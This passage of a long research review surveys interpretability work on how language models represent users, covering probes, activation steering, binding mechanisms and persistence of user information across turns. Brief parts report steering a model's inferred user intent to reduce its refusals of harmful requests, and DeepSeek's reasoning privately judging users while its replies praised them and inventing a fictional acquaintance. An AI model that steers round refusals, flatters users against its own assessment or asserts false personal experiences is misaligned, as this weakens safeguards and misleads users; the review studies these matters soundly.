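The directions also reflect any confusion between user attributes and other traits or topics in the conversations used to find them. Chen and colleagues call the analysis delicate because of confounding variables, and they had to drop "non-binary" as a gender category after the generated conversations and the probes confused it with sexual orientation. A confusion between having a low income and talking about cheap travel would be harder to notice.

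### What a model's answers assume about the user

A model can be wrong about its user, so the user's true attributes are not always the right standard for a readout of the model's activations. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organization, instead used what they call the model's revealed belief.

Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the model gives the rate for the euro, it has answered as though the user lived in France or a neighboring country. To measure such assumptions, the researchers add follow-up questions z₁, ..., z_k to a conversation x and collect the model's answers yᵢ = M([x; zᵢ]). Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value of the user attribute (here, location) each answer assumes, with "none of the above" as an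 option. The average of these judgments gives a probability p(a) for each value a, and the most probable value is called the revealed belief.

Choi and colleagues applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B with three collections of text. The largest, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes. Each example combines a developer's instruction that reveals something about the user, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", with a question whose answer should depend on it. They kept an example only if the model's revealed belief matched the intended value a and

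p(a) > p_baseline(a) + 0.01,

where p_baseline(a) comes from the same question without the instruction. This prevents a default from counting as an inference, since a model that assumes everyone is American will be right about American users.

About 79,000 of 399,000 examples passed for the smaller model, and 110,000 of 422,000 for the larger one. Some of the rest were poor questions, but information about a user evidently often had no clear effect on the answer, even when the developer's instruction supplied it. The study's results on SynthSys therefore apply to cases where the user's attribute affected the answer.

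In SelfDescribe, the second collection, language models wrote hints in the voice of an imaginary user, who might mention needing a bowl of kimchi stew to start the day. The user then asks for a Wikipedia-style box of facts about themselves. The collection covers gender, country, occupation and religion.

The third, PRISM, contains real conversations by people who had filled in a survey about themselves. The researchers struggled to find neutral follow-up questions. When they asked for a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always a woman. Two requests worked, one for a box of facts and one for an obituary, but only for gender and only with the smaller model. The researchers kept the conversations in which both answers indicated the same gender, whether or not it was the user's.

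That choice makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the conversations where the two answers disagreed. The model may have had no stable assumption about the user in those conversations, so the results don't show how common a stable assumption is.

### A decoder that answers questions about activations

Choi and colleagues trained a decoder to extract the revealed belief. The decoder is a second language model that starts as a copy of the model under study and answers questions about the original model's activations in ordinary language. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question such as "What does the model believe is the gender?" The researchers replace the activations at the question marks with activations from the original model, then train the decoder to give answers that agree with the original model's behavior.

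The decoder received activations from the user's question but not from the developer's instruction, so it couldn't read the instruction directly. The training set excluded six attributes, including gender and age, to test whether the decoder could handle new ones. The decoder often did at least as well as asking the model directly, but in SelfDescribe it did so only for gender.

A readout passes the consistency test if it matches the revealed belief. It passes the control test if changing the activations to alter the readout also alters the model's behavior in the same way.

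On PRISM, the decoder matched users' stated gender 61% of the time, and the model's answers to direct questions matched it 56% of the time. Always guessing the most common gender would be right about half the time in the full collection, so neither method predicted users' gender well. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which was better than a probe trained on users' stated gender. With the larger model, the decoder matched stated gender only 47% of the time. Direct questions matched it just 26% or 6% of the time, depending on their format, perhaps because the model often declined to guess, as Llama-2-Chat had.

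The 73% shows that the readout followed the model's behavior more closely than the facts. However, the decoder started as a copy of the same model. If it could recover the user's words from the activations, it might make its own guess about the user, and it would tend to make the same mistakes as the original. The consistency test can't distinguish this from the decoder reading an assumption the original model had already made.

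### Reading from one layer and steering through all of them

The control test goes further. To change a user's gender from female to male, the researchers wrote questions with the answers they wanted the decoder to give. They then adjusted the activations h in 20 small steps, roughly according to

h ← h + η ∇ₕ log p(desired answer | question, h),

where ∇ₕ gives the direction in which the desired answer becomes likelier fastest and η controls the step size. Finally, they put the adjusted activations back into the original model and examined what it wrote.

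Choi and colleagues found that a decoder given activations from one middle layer read user attributes about as well as one given activations from every layer. But steering worked much better with every layer. Adjusting all the layers moved the model's answers toward the target for most of the attribute pairs they tried, while steering with the single-layer decoder changed that decoder's answers but had much less effect on the model's behavior.

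One possible reason is that the model can get the same information in other ways. When it writes a reply, its early layers can still use the user's original words, which a change in a middle layer doesn't affect. The adjustment may also have changed the decoder's output because of a quirk in the decoder, without changing anything the model uses.

In other comparisons too, decoders that read well didn't always steer well. One trained on a more general set of questions read SelfDescribe almost perfectly but steered less well. Another, which received a different set of numbers from each layer, was about as good at reading but couldn't steer the model at all.

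A further experiment tests whether the decoder is only guessing from the user's words. The researchers traced which neurons, the individual units inside a layer, strongly influenced the model's answer about the user's country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then changed the activity of these neurons while the model processed the user's message. Stronger settings for the France neurons made the model more likely to name France as the user's country, and the decoder's answers followed the change reasonably closely. The user's words stayed the same and the decoder had no training on such edits, so it must have been responding to something in the altered activations.

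A later decoder, described in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), passes the activations through a limited set of concepts and also identifies user attributes accurately.

### What else changes with one attribute

The France neurons might respond whenever France comes up, including in a question about French cheese. To find out whether an intervention is specific, researchers have to measure its effects on other attributes and other behavior.

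An intervention can change one user attribute without changing the others only if the attributes have different directions. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides information about users into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with several subcategories. It reports that these form low-dimensional subspaces of the activations rather than one general "user" direction. A subspace contains every combination of a few directions, such as N₁v₁ + N₂v₂ for two of them, so it allows more kinds of change than a single direction. Interventions along directions in these subspaces shifted the user profile that the model inferred.

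Holmov and colleagues found less separation between some attributes. Their directions for good intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational style were almost the same, with an average cosine of 0.91. This may be partly because their data contains many attempts to get around safety training, and a user who makes such attempts may seem hostile, distrustful and ill-intentioned at once.

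One steering method compresses a model's activations into 128 numbers. During training, a second copy of the model receives these numbers and a question about the user, but not the conversation. If it gives the same answer as the original, the numbers must contain the information it needed. To steer the model from "male" to "female", for instance, the method adds the difference between the two groups' average numbers.

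In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the model's answers about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the ordinary activations and 13% for a random change of the same size. It also changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. Some of these changes are not faults, because a model that comes to represent a user as poorer might reasonably revise its guess about the user's education. But 37% seems too high to assume that each attribute can be changed independently.

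### Removing one attribute from a conversation

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried to remove the influence of hints about the user on a model's answers. They had GPT-4o write matched conversations with and without cues to race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games. Every conversation ended with a request for five movies. Cues that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models they tested, but cues that the user was White didn't shift any model's recommendations.

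To find the layers responsible, they ran a model on the neutral conversation and replaced its activations at the last token of one layer with those from the matching conversation with cues. If D(p, q) measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement reproduces is approximately

1 − D(p_replaced, p_cued) / D(p_neutral, p_cued).

A share of 1 means that the replacement fully reproduces the effect of the cues on the next token. Unlike an arbitrary push, the replacement is a change that a conversation produced. But it copies everything in the activations, including the topic. At the last layer, the share has to be 1 because the model calculates the next token from the replaced activations, so a high share there is not evidence of a user representation.

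The removal experiment targets a narrower change. Yan and colleagues averaged the differences between conversations with and without a cue to get a direction v of length 1, then replaced the activations h with

h′ = h − α(v·h)v.

Setting α = 1 removes the part of h that lies along v. The experiments also used values up to 5. At α = 5, a component of size 1 becomes −4, so the strongest settings push h in the opposite direction.

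They tested three models on conversations with cues to two attributes at once. The changes below are in the percentage of recommended movies that GPT-4o associated with each attribute:

| Model and cues | Direction removed | Movies for that attribute | Movies for the other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, race and gender | Gender | −16.9 points | +0.4 points |
| Llama, race and gender | Race | −3.0 points | +0.2 points |
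| Mistral, gender and age | Age | −2.4 points | +2.7 points |
| Llama, gender and age | Age | +0.2 points | −2.8 points |

The first row is the clearest success. In the last row, the intervention failed to affect its target and affected gender instead. Recommendations tied to the target fell significantly in seven of the 18 settings, and the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those. For one pair of cues with Qwen3-8B, recommendations tied to race fell by 13.0 points and those tied to age fell by 10.4. These results favor the method because each setting uses the value of α that reduced the target most. Even at α = 5, scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.8 points.

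Removing an attribute's influence is easier than removing it without affecting other attributes. The directions for different attributes may overlap, or the cues for an attribute may share other content that the averages pick up.

### Could steering change only the style or the topic?

Steering might change an answer without affecting anything that represents the user. Garg found that the wording of the dashboard study's conversations revealed the user's age, so a "child" direction built from them might represent childish text rather than a child user, and make the replies childish. A direction could also represent a topic. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, a model can recommend films about Black families because they fit the topic, without representing the user as Black.

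The data from Yan and colleagues at least partly fit the topic explanation. The researchers tried to reconstruct the change in activations caused by two cues together from the changes caused by each cue alone. The reconstruction scored 0.646 on average (1 is perfect) within the same conversation, but only 0.095 when the separate changes came from a different conversation about the same attributes. If the cues mainly changed a common representation of race or gender, the changes should have carried over much better. The researchers acknowledge that their design doesn't separate a representation of the user's demographics from a continuation of the topic.

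Topic also matters in real conversations. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added questions about salaries, benefits and other matters to the end of conversations from PRISM and another collection. They then compared the answers given to pairs of users. These are the average differences in the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
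|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

A different topic adds $183.50 on average and a different group adds $14.50. Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that models had trouble inferring demographics from these conversations. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always choosing the most common answer for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Steering can show how an answer would change if the model represented a user as older or female, but ordinary conversations may rarely produce that representation.

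Still, a conversation's topic can suggest something about the user. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, and those about tight budgets or job searches led to lower ones. The models could have inferred that these users were rich or poor, and income was not among the attributes in the study. The finding is stronger evidence against routine inferences about gender or ethnicity than against user representations in general.

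*What Kind of User Are You?* best answers the style objection by comparing steering the model with stating the attribute in the prompt. A plain statement that the user is a child contains almost no childish wording, so if the steering direction represented only that wording, it should have changed the answers differently from the statement. Chen and colleagues found that both had the same effect. Style also can't easily explain the gradual change in prices, since an expensive lamp and a cheap one can appear in identical sentences.

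This comparison doesn't rule out a topic effect, because a statement about a user's low income also brings up money. In the refusal experiments of Holmov and colleagues, changing the user's inferred intent made the model less likely to refuse the same harmful request, while changing the inferred gender did little more than a random push. A topic effect could also explain part of this result, because their direction for bad intent may partly represent harmful requests, which many of their conversations contained.

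A direction can also have different effects in different conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering toward treating questions as factual worked roughly as expected with an empty prompt, but had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras. A result from a user's first message might therefore not hold later in the conversation. *UPSHIFT* (2026) builds a steering direction from each user's past conversations and includes two controls that could help in other experiments. One replaces a user's direction with another user's, and the other reverses its sign.

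To test for a topic effect, researchers could steer a model along a direction meant to represent "the user has a low income" and have the user request two lists of lamps, one for her classroom, which she pays for herself, and one for a museum with a generous budget. If the direction represents cheap goods, the lamps on both lists should get cheaper, but if it represents the user's income, prices should fall mainly on the classroom list.

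## Whether the reader is one distinct and lasting participant

Steering a model toward "the user has a low income" can show that an answer depends on one attribute. But a reader has many attributes, which stay the same from one message to the next. To represent the teacher as a participant, a model would have to distinguish her from her pupils, Mr. Novak and itself, and still do so ten messages later. Researchers have mostly studied these two requirements separately, using story characters and invented speakers.

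### The other speaker in a dialogue

The most detailed evidence on whether models keep speakers apart comes from research on emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. To find a direction for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "calm", they averaged the model's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. Steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and behavior.

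A direction of this kind doesn't indicate whose emotion it is. In one test, a user felt great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" direction became more active during the user's message, although the user was cheerful, so it seems to have reflected the danger of the situation.

To find out whether the model distinguishes one speaker's emotions from another's, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose the two speakers' emotions independently. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then calculated four directions for every emotion, depending on who had the emotion and whose turn the activations came from:

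| | Activations from the human's turns | Activations from the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two directions in the top row were not similar, which suggests that the model has no special direction for the user's fear. The two "present speaker" directions closely resembled each other, as did the two "other speaker" directions, but a present-speaker direction and an other-speaker direction from the same turns were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine close to 0. The model therefore encodes the user's fear in one way while the user is speaking and in an almost unrelated way while the assistant is speaking.

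The pattern stayed the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" and when they presented the dialogue as a story told by the assistant. They found no significant sign of a representation specific to the user or the assistant.

This is more information than "you" requires, because the pronoun refers to the addressee without describing her. The other-speaker activations differ according to whether she is afraid or calm, even if every pronoun is the same. But they don't represent her as a particular reader, because the model uses the same direction for anyone who is the other speaker. That may be enough in a chat between two parties, where the other speaker during the assistant's turn is always the user. It would not be enough if the teacher and a pupil shared a keyboard and both wrote in the user's turn. The other-speaker directions also seem to include how the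 present speaker might react, so the direction for the other speaker's fear may partly represent a gentle reply.

The method could also miss a constant signal for "this is the user." If the researchers subtracted an average here, as they did with the stories, that signal would have cancelled out because it would be present for every emotion. The results count against a special direction for the user's fear, but a model could still use one direction for fear in general and a separate marker for the person who is afraid.

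### No permanent place for the user

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a similar pattern for character traits. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight people, with four sentences about each that implied a trait such as patience or bravery. Their probe had several sets of weights, which they call slots, and it learned which slot best predicted each person's trait at each point in the text. One slot predicted the trait of whoever the text was currently describing, and another predicted the trait of the person described just before. The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11).

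When the user and the assistant took turns describing people, the same two slots appeared. Neither slot belonged to the user or the assistant throughout the conversation. The researchers then had the user and the assistant each use one turn to describe themselves, with sentences such as "I find myself drawn to jigsaw puzzles". This made no clear difference, and two larger models also didn't treat self-descriptions specially. The user and the assistant differed only in that information from the user remained readable slightly longer.

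However, the self-descriptions were part of a game of inventing characters, and nothing later in the conversation depended on who the user was. A model might treat a user's self-description differently if she then asked for advice.

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested which copy of a trait the model uses. In a list that begins "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe can read Alice's height from the activations at Bob's words. But when the model had to report whether the list included anyone tall, changing the activations at Alice's words affected its answer, while changing those at Bob's words had almost no effect. The copy at Bob's words mattered for questions that relate neighbors in the list, such as who came after Alice. So a probe might find the teacher's attributes in the activations of a reply even if the model retrieves them from her original message.

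### How a model keeps track of who is who

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a mechanism for binding in 2024, which Bogdan and Lindsey summarize. When a model processes "Alice prepares food", it adds a vector created at "Alice" to the activations at "food". Because both words then carry the same vector, the model can later take it from "Alice" and search for its match.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out a more complete version for beliefs. Suppose that in a story Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to their account, the model answers in four steps:

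1. While processing the story, it assigns each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the activations at "coffee", so that this word carries the label "second character, second object".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model recreates the label and searches the earlier text for a match. It does this through attention, the operation by which a layer mixes in numbers from earlier tokens. The match supplies the ID "second drink".
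4. It uses this ID to go back once more and fetch the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. To test the account, they ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on pairs of stories. The second story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so the correct answer became the first drink mentioned, for example tea. They then copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the first. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so it had already fetched the word by then. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer".

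Beer is the wrong answer to both questions, but it is the first drink in the first story. So the activations in those middle layers must have contained something like "the first drink" rather than the name of a drink. A model that relied on loose associations between words would be unlikely to make this mistake.

If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another ID that links the two characters. It uses that ID to look up Carla's actions and update what Bob believes.

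Prakash and colleagues used only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, and all the people in them were characters. The same mechanism could link "seven-year-olds" to the class in the moon request. But being the first person mentioned doesn't make someone the person who will read the reply, so the model would also need to link one of the people mentioned to the user's role marker. The experiments don't test for such a link.

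Models can also fail at binding for purely grammatical reasons. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where two people have different relations to the same word. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about these sentences, and much larger open models regularly made mistakes. Most models did almost perfectly when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also did well on the combined sentences. If the teacher writes "I will check and my pupils will read the explanation", a weaker model might therefore confuse who checks it with who reads it, even if it represents both the teacher and the pupils.

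### The author of the prompt and the reader of the reply

As the Reddit comments showed, a probe for "the user" may detect the author of a message rather than the reader of the reply. If the author and the reader are different people, the model's answers can help tell the two roles apart.

Suppose a child types, "why dose the moon chang shape, my grandad will read it, he was an astronomer". The author is a child, but the reader is an expert. A model that writes for the author should use short words, while one that writes for the reader can mention the angle between the sun and the moon. In a second prompt, the grandfather asks in technical language and says that the child will read the reply. Comparing the two replies would show how much the answer depends on the author's style and how much on the stated reader.

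Representing authors clearly helps a model during general training, because an author's age, mood and expertise help predict their next words. Facts about readers help only indirectly, through what the author assumed about them. A letter to a child uses simple words because its author expected a child to read it, and the words would be the same even if the letter never reached the child. A model therefore learns from such text what authors assume about their readers.

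One way to test whether a model anticipates its reader is to have it write the user's next message. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) did this with 11 open models in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*. After a model answered a question, they inserted a marker for the user's turn and let the model continue. Another language model judged whether the new message reacted to the answer, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

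Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family were much better at school math problems, with accuracy rising from about 41% to 96.8%. But when the software always chose the most probable token, five of the eight models never produced a genuine reaction to a math answer. Several mid-sized models mostly repeated the original question. With more random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B produced genuine reactions 22% of the time on the math problems and 35.9% of the time on difficult science questions. Cutting off the end of math answers made reactions much more common, including messages such as "Complete your answer."

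A model that repeats the question seems to have learned what this author writes but not how a reader would respond. But a real user who gets the right answer to a math problem often has nothing more to say, so a good reaction is hard to define. The models may also use information about the reader in their own turns without being able to write the reader's turns.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) compares the two roles more directly, using what real users reported thinking. Three leading models had to infer why a user had written a message and how the user had reacted to the reply. Another model scored the guesses from 1 to 5 for similarity to what the user had reported:

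| Model | User's reason for writing | User's reaction to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |

All three models were better at guessing the user's reason for writing, which concerns the user as an author, than the user's reaction, which concerns the user as a reader. This was true even though they could see the user's next message, if there was one, when guessing the reaction. But reactions may be harder for anyone to guess, and *ThoughtTrace* describes both kinds of thought as difficult for the models.

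### The user as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that could explain why the user seems to have no special place. It compares a language model to an author. On this view, the model learns during general training to simulate the people in its training text, such as real individuals, fictional characters and participants in web forums. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, who appears in dialogues with a user.

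Marks and colleagues focus mainly on the Assistant, but Sofroniew and colleagues make the comparison explicitly and include the user among the characters whose emotions the model has to track. If this is right, the model represents the teacher with the same resources that it uses for Linda or David in a story. That fits the similar results for the user and "Person 1", and the lack of special treatment for self-descriptions. The three works aren't fully independent, though, because Jack Lindsey is an author of all of them. A model might also reuse its representations because that is efficient, whether or not it resembles a novelist.

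The theory implies that in the reply "You could start with a ball and a lamp", the Assistant uses "you" to address the user character, while the model, as author, addresses nobody. Clark's dictated letter similarly has one conversation on top of another. The character may also differ from the actual reader, as when the retired engineer types the teacher's sentence.

The comparison with a novel fails in one respect, because the user character is tied to an actual person, although only through what that person types. A novelist decides what Linda does next, but the teacher writes her own messages, and any of them can contradict what the model has inferred so far. If she mentions that she is really a nurse preparing a talk, the model has to revise the character.

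The user-turn experiments fit the theory less well. A novelist with a clear idea of both characters should be able to write the next line for either, but many of the models that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested rarely wrote a plausible next line for the user. All of the models had been trained further as chatbots, which may have made them better at writing the Assistant's lines and worse at writing the user's. Running the test on the same models before that training would show whether they had once written the user's lines better. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their theory explains what AI assistants do.

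### "The user" in the working and "you" in the reply

Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, and there they usually call the person they are answering "the user". The software developer Ronacher points out in a blog post of August 2026 that this working is ordinary text the model produces as part of its response, though companies often hide it. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, special markers put the working in an "analysis" channel and the reply in a "final" one. A model can therefore refer to the same person as "the user" in its working and "you" in its reply, all within one response.

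"The user" is useful because, unlike "you", it refers to the same participant no matter whose turn it is. A model can bind descriptions to it in plain text, as in "the user teaches seven-year-olds", and this seems to be the kind of evidence that is hard to get from probes.

In *“Reasoning” in Large Language Models*, Bylieva (2026) examined the written reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek in Russian-language chats. The model's replies tended to praise the users' writing, but its reasoning also assessed the users themselves, sometimes unfavorably. When DeepSeek couldn't read a photograph of some lecture notes, its reasoning described the user as apparently a medical student who had taken the picture in a hurry and might have mistaken the subject. The reasoning also included a reminder not to belittle the student's effort.

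In another case, a user kept asking where to hide a body. The working listed a criminal motive, dark humor and severe distress as possible explanations, and later added that the user might be testing the model or writing fiction. DeepSeek decided to provide crisis phone numbers because, even if the request was a provocation, someone real might be reading the conversation and need them. This reasoning explicitly separates the apparent author of the prompt from a possible reader of the reply.

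Bylieva selected individual cases and did not count how often such remarks occur. The remarks also can't be taken at face value, because a model's reasoning can contain statements that are plausible for a human writer but false of the model. In its reasoning about a medical question, DeepSeek mentioned an acquaintance who was always cold and turned out to have low hemoglobin, but a language model has no such acquaintance. A sentence about "the user" could also appear because a human writer might plausibly say it.

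A model can also name a person and her beliefs without using them in its judgment. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) studied sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which are odd to assert even though they could be true. In their written working, the models either cited a known rule about such sentences or reinterpreted the sentence to make sense of it. They never reasoned from the speaker's evidence and beliefs to what she could reasonably assert. The paper also cites earlier findings that a model's written working doesn't always match the computation that produces its answer.

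*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) proposes showing users of conversational user interfaces (CUIs) lines such as "I think the user may have an emotional need that they wish to discuss." Such lines would be even weaker evidence of what a model represents if developers trained it to write them for the user's benefit.

Editing the model's written reasoning would be a better test than reading it. Researchers could change "a medical student" to "a professor of medicine" and let the model write the reply from there. If the vocabulary, the tone and the amount of explanation all changed, the written description would be serving as a shared state. The representation would then be partly in the text, where the model can use it to generate later tokens.

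### What remains after a few turns

A model's representation of a participant should also last. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a state that stays active for as long as a speaker has an emotion, even while the speaker talks about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it, or discussed an unrelated matter. The classifier identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases when the emotion was hidden, and in 39% when a character with an unexpressed emotion discussed a neutral topic. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

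But when the researchers ran the classifier on ordinary documents, it responded weakly, and the passages that triggered it most had little to do with emotion. They suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. They conclude that a persistent emotional state, if there is one, either has a form that simple probes can't detect or is implicit in the model's keys and values, which are lists of numbers that attention layers calculate for every token. At each later token, these layers compare another list of numbers with the keys to find what is relevant, then use the corresponding values. Information stored this way is available throughout the conversation without being active at every point.

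*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a blog post by Harshil Kamdar that has not been peer reviewed, tests this possibility for a user's beliefs. Kamdar used a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and 121 claims, such as the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space. GPT-5-mini played users who believed a claim, disbelieved it or were unsure. After three to six turns on other topics, the user returned to the claim with a neutral question. Kamdar trained probes to predict the user's belief and, separately, whether the claim was true, then tested them on claims not used in training.

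| Predicted property | Probe | Words alone |
|---|---|---|
| User's belief, just after the user reveals it | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| User's belief, after the other topics | 81.7% | 57.9% |
| Truth of the claim, after the other topics | 78.3% | 54.5% |

The probe was less accurate after the other topics, but that result is more informative because the wording baseline also dropped. By Garg's measure, with a ceiling of 1, the probe closed (0.817 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) = 0.57 of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, compared with 0.49 at the start.

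Kamdar then blocked attention from the last token of the user's final message to the first message, in every layer, and trained new probes. Their accuracy on the user's belief fell to between 38% and 40%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. Their accuracy on the truth of the claim stayed above 80%, so the block had not simply disrupted the model. The turns in between could still attend to the first message, and the last token could still attend to those turns, so if the model had been passing the belief along from turn to turn, some of it should have remained. The model seems to have retrieved the belief from the first message when the subject came up again.

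Kamdar tried to control the model's behavior by steering it from "the user thinks this is false" toward "the user thinks this is true", but this had no reliable effect on its answers. The directions for different claims had an average cosine of only about 0.15, so there may be no general direction for a user's agreement with a claim, at least in a model of this size. Kamdar also tried copying activations between conversations, but this often produced unusable text, possibly because of a bug. The results are therefore stronger evidence of what a probe can read from the model than of what the model uses. Kamdar notes that blocking attention doesn't prove that no persistent state exists.

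Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's attribute probes stayed accurate for more than five turns. This doesn't conflict with Kamdar's result, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't block attention, so their models could have looked up the attribute each time.

### Old information that stays in the conversation

Dokme and Heck (2026) provide larger and better-controlled evidence in *Lost with a Map*, though it concerns what users want, not who they are. They studied eight models from four families on conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel, where the model has to turn the user's wishes into a database search.

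Just before the model wrote its search, probes could detect quite well which kinds of requirement were active, such as a price range, but could seldom identify the specific values. Three turns after a user stated a value, probes identified it with 96% to 99% accuracy from the activations at the original words, but with only 18% to 31% accuracy from those just before the model acted. When the researchers supplied the requirement's name, such as "price range", accuracy at that name rose to between 62% and 94%. The models therefore seem to keep track of which kinds of requirement are active and retrieve the values when needed.

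They also depend on the original words. Dokme and Heck provide the causal evidence for this that Kamdar's experiment lacks. When they blocked attention to the place where the user had stated a value, the share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference.

Looking things up becomes harder when a user changes what she said earlier. Suppose the teacher first writes that her pupils are seven and later corrects this to nine. In a model that processes text from left to right, the correction can't alter the activations at the earlier message, where "seven" remains. Dokme and Heck found that after an update, probes could recover both the old and new values at their original positions. But a probe at the point of action identified the current value with only 48% to 59% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%.

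The larger models nevertheless often chose correctly. One test used pairs of conversations that were identical except for a final cue about which of two values applied. Llama-70B got both versions right in 72% of pairs and Qwen-7B in 3%. The larger models must have had information about which value was current, even though the probes couldn't detect it.

Values the user had replaced still influenced the models. Blocking the words that introduced a value reduced the model's preference for it by 14.7 units on a logarithmic scale if the value was current, and by 6.3 if it had been replaced. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new value. Four turns later, four depended more on the old value and the other four showed no clear difference. In the teacher's case, the explanation might suit nine-year-olds at first and then drift back toward seven-year-olds.

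### Whether looking something up counts as representing it

Most of this evidence suggests that models retrieve information about a user when it is needed rather than keeping it continuously active. Whether this counts as maintaining a representation depends partly on what "maintaining" means.

There is a good case that a model still represents its reader when it isn't using the information it has stored about them. People don't constantly think about their friends' birthdays, but they still know them. A model's keys and values remain available for as long as the text is in its input, and they hold more than a copy of the words. In the lookback account, the model attaches labels to "coffee" before it has a question to answer, so it has already partly connected people with facts. Stored information can also meet the three conditions for a representation: probes can read it, blocking access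 to it changes the output, and it can be wrong about the user.

The case against is that a model could store information about a reader as a filing cabinet does, without representing the reader as one lasting participant. These experiments do not show that the model combines its separate entries into one description of the user. When the teacher corrects the age of her class, the old entry remains, and the model has to choose between the two each time. If the first message drops out of the input, the model loses whatever it knew only from that message. Simple retrieval would not meet the standard in *Mind Modeling* (2026), which requires a system to form explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals and emotions, revise them as evidence comes in, and carry them over from one interaction to the next.

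Retrieval is enough for the definition used here, because a state can represent something about the reader when the model uses it, even if the state hasn't been active all along. But a model that represents the reader as one lasting participant should also keep its information about her consistent, and the results on outdated values suggest that models often have trouble with this.

Writing out its reasoning might help a model keep track of its reader. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a reasoning model can bring an earlier person back into the current slot by mentioning them again. A line such as "the user's class is nine, not seven" would put the corrected fact in one recent place, where the model can use it for the rest of the response.

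Researchers could also use a correction as a test. Several turns after the teacher changes the age from seven to nine, they could ask for a reading list, a safety note for an experiment with a lamp, and an explanation of eclipses. If the model has one updated description of her class, all three should suit nine-year-olds. If it looks up the age separately each time, some might still suit seven-year-olds, even within the same reply.

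## From representing a reader to being aware of one

Even if a model keeps one updated description of the teacher's class and uses it for every task, it may not be aware of the teacher. Whether it is depends on what "aware" means.

### What awareness could add

In one sense, people are aware of something if they can report it and use it for whatever they are doing. Philosophers call this access consciousness. A driver deep in conversation may steer around a pothole without being able to tell her passenger that there was one. The pothole affected her steering, but she was not aware of it in this sense.

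Higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal helped develop, are stricter, because under them a mental state is conscious only if the person also has a thought about being in that state. Other philosophers use "aware" to mean felt experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to notice that someone is looking at you.

| Sense of awareness | What the model would need in the teacher's case | What experiments can show |
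|---|---|---|
| Access | Information about her that it can report and use for any task | Whether changing the information changes both reports and other tasks |
| Higher-order state | A further state that represents its own assumption about her | Whether it can detect a change in that assumption, though a correct report may have other causes |
| Felt experience | Something that it is like for the model to address her | Nothing that researchers agree on |

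### Information that a model can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for access in several of Anthropic's Claude models. They started from global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialized processes working in parallel. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read.

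To find something similar in a language model, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations h at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token t or a later token t′. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

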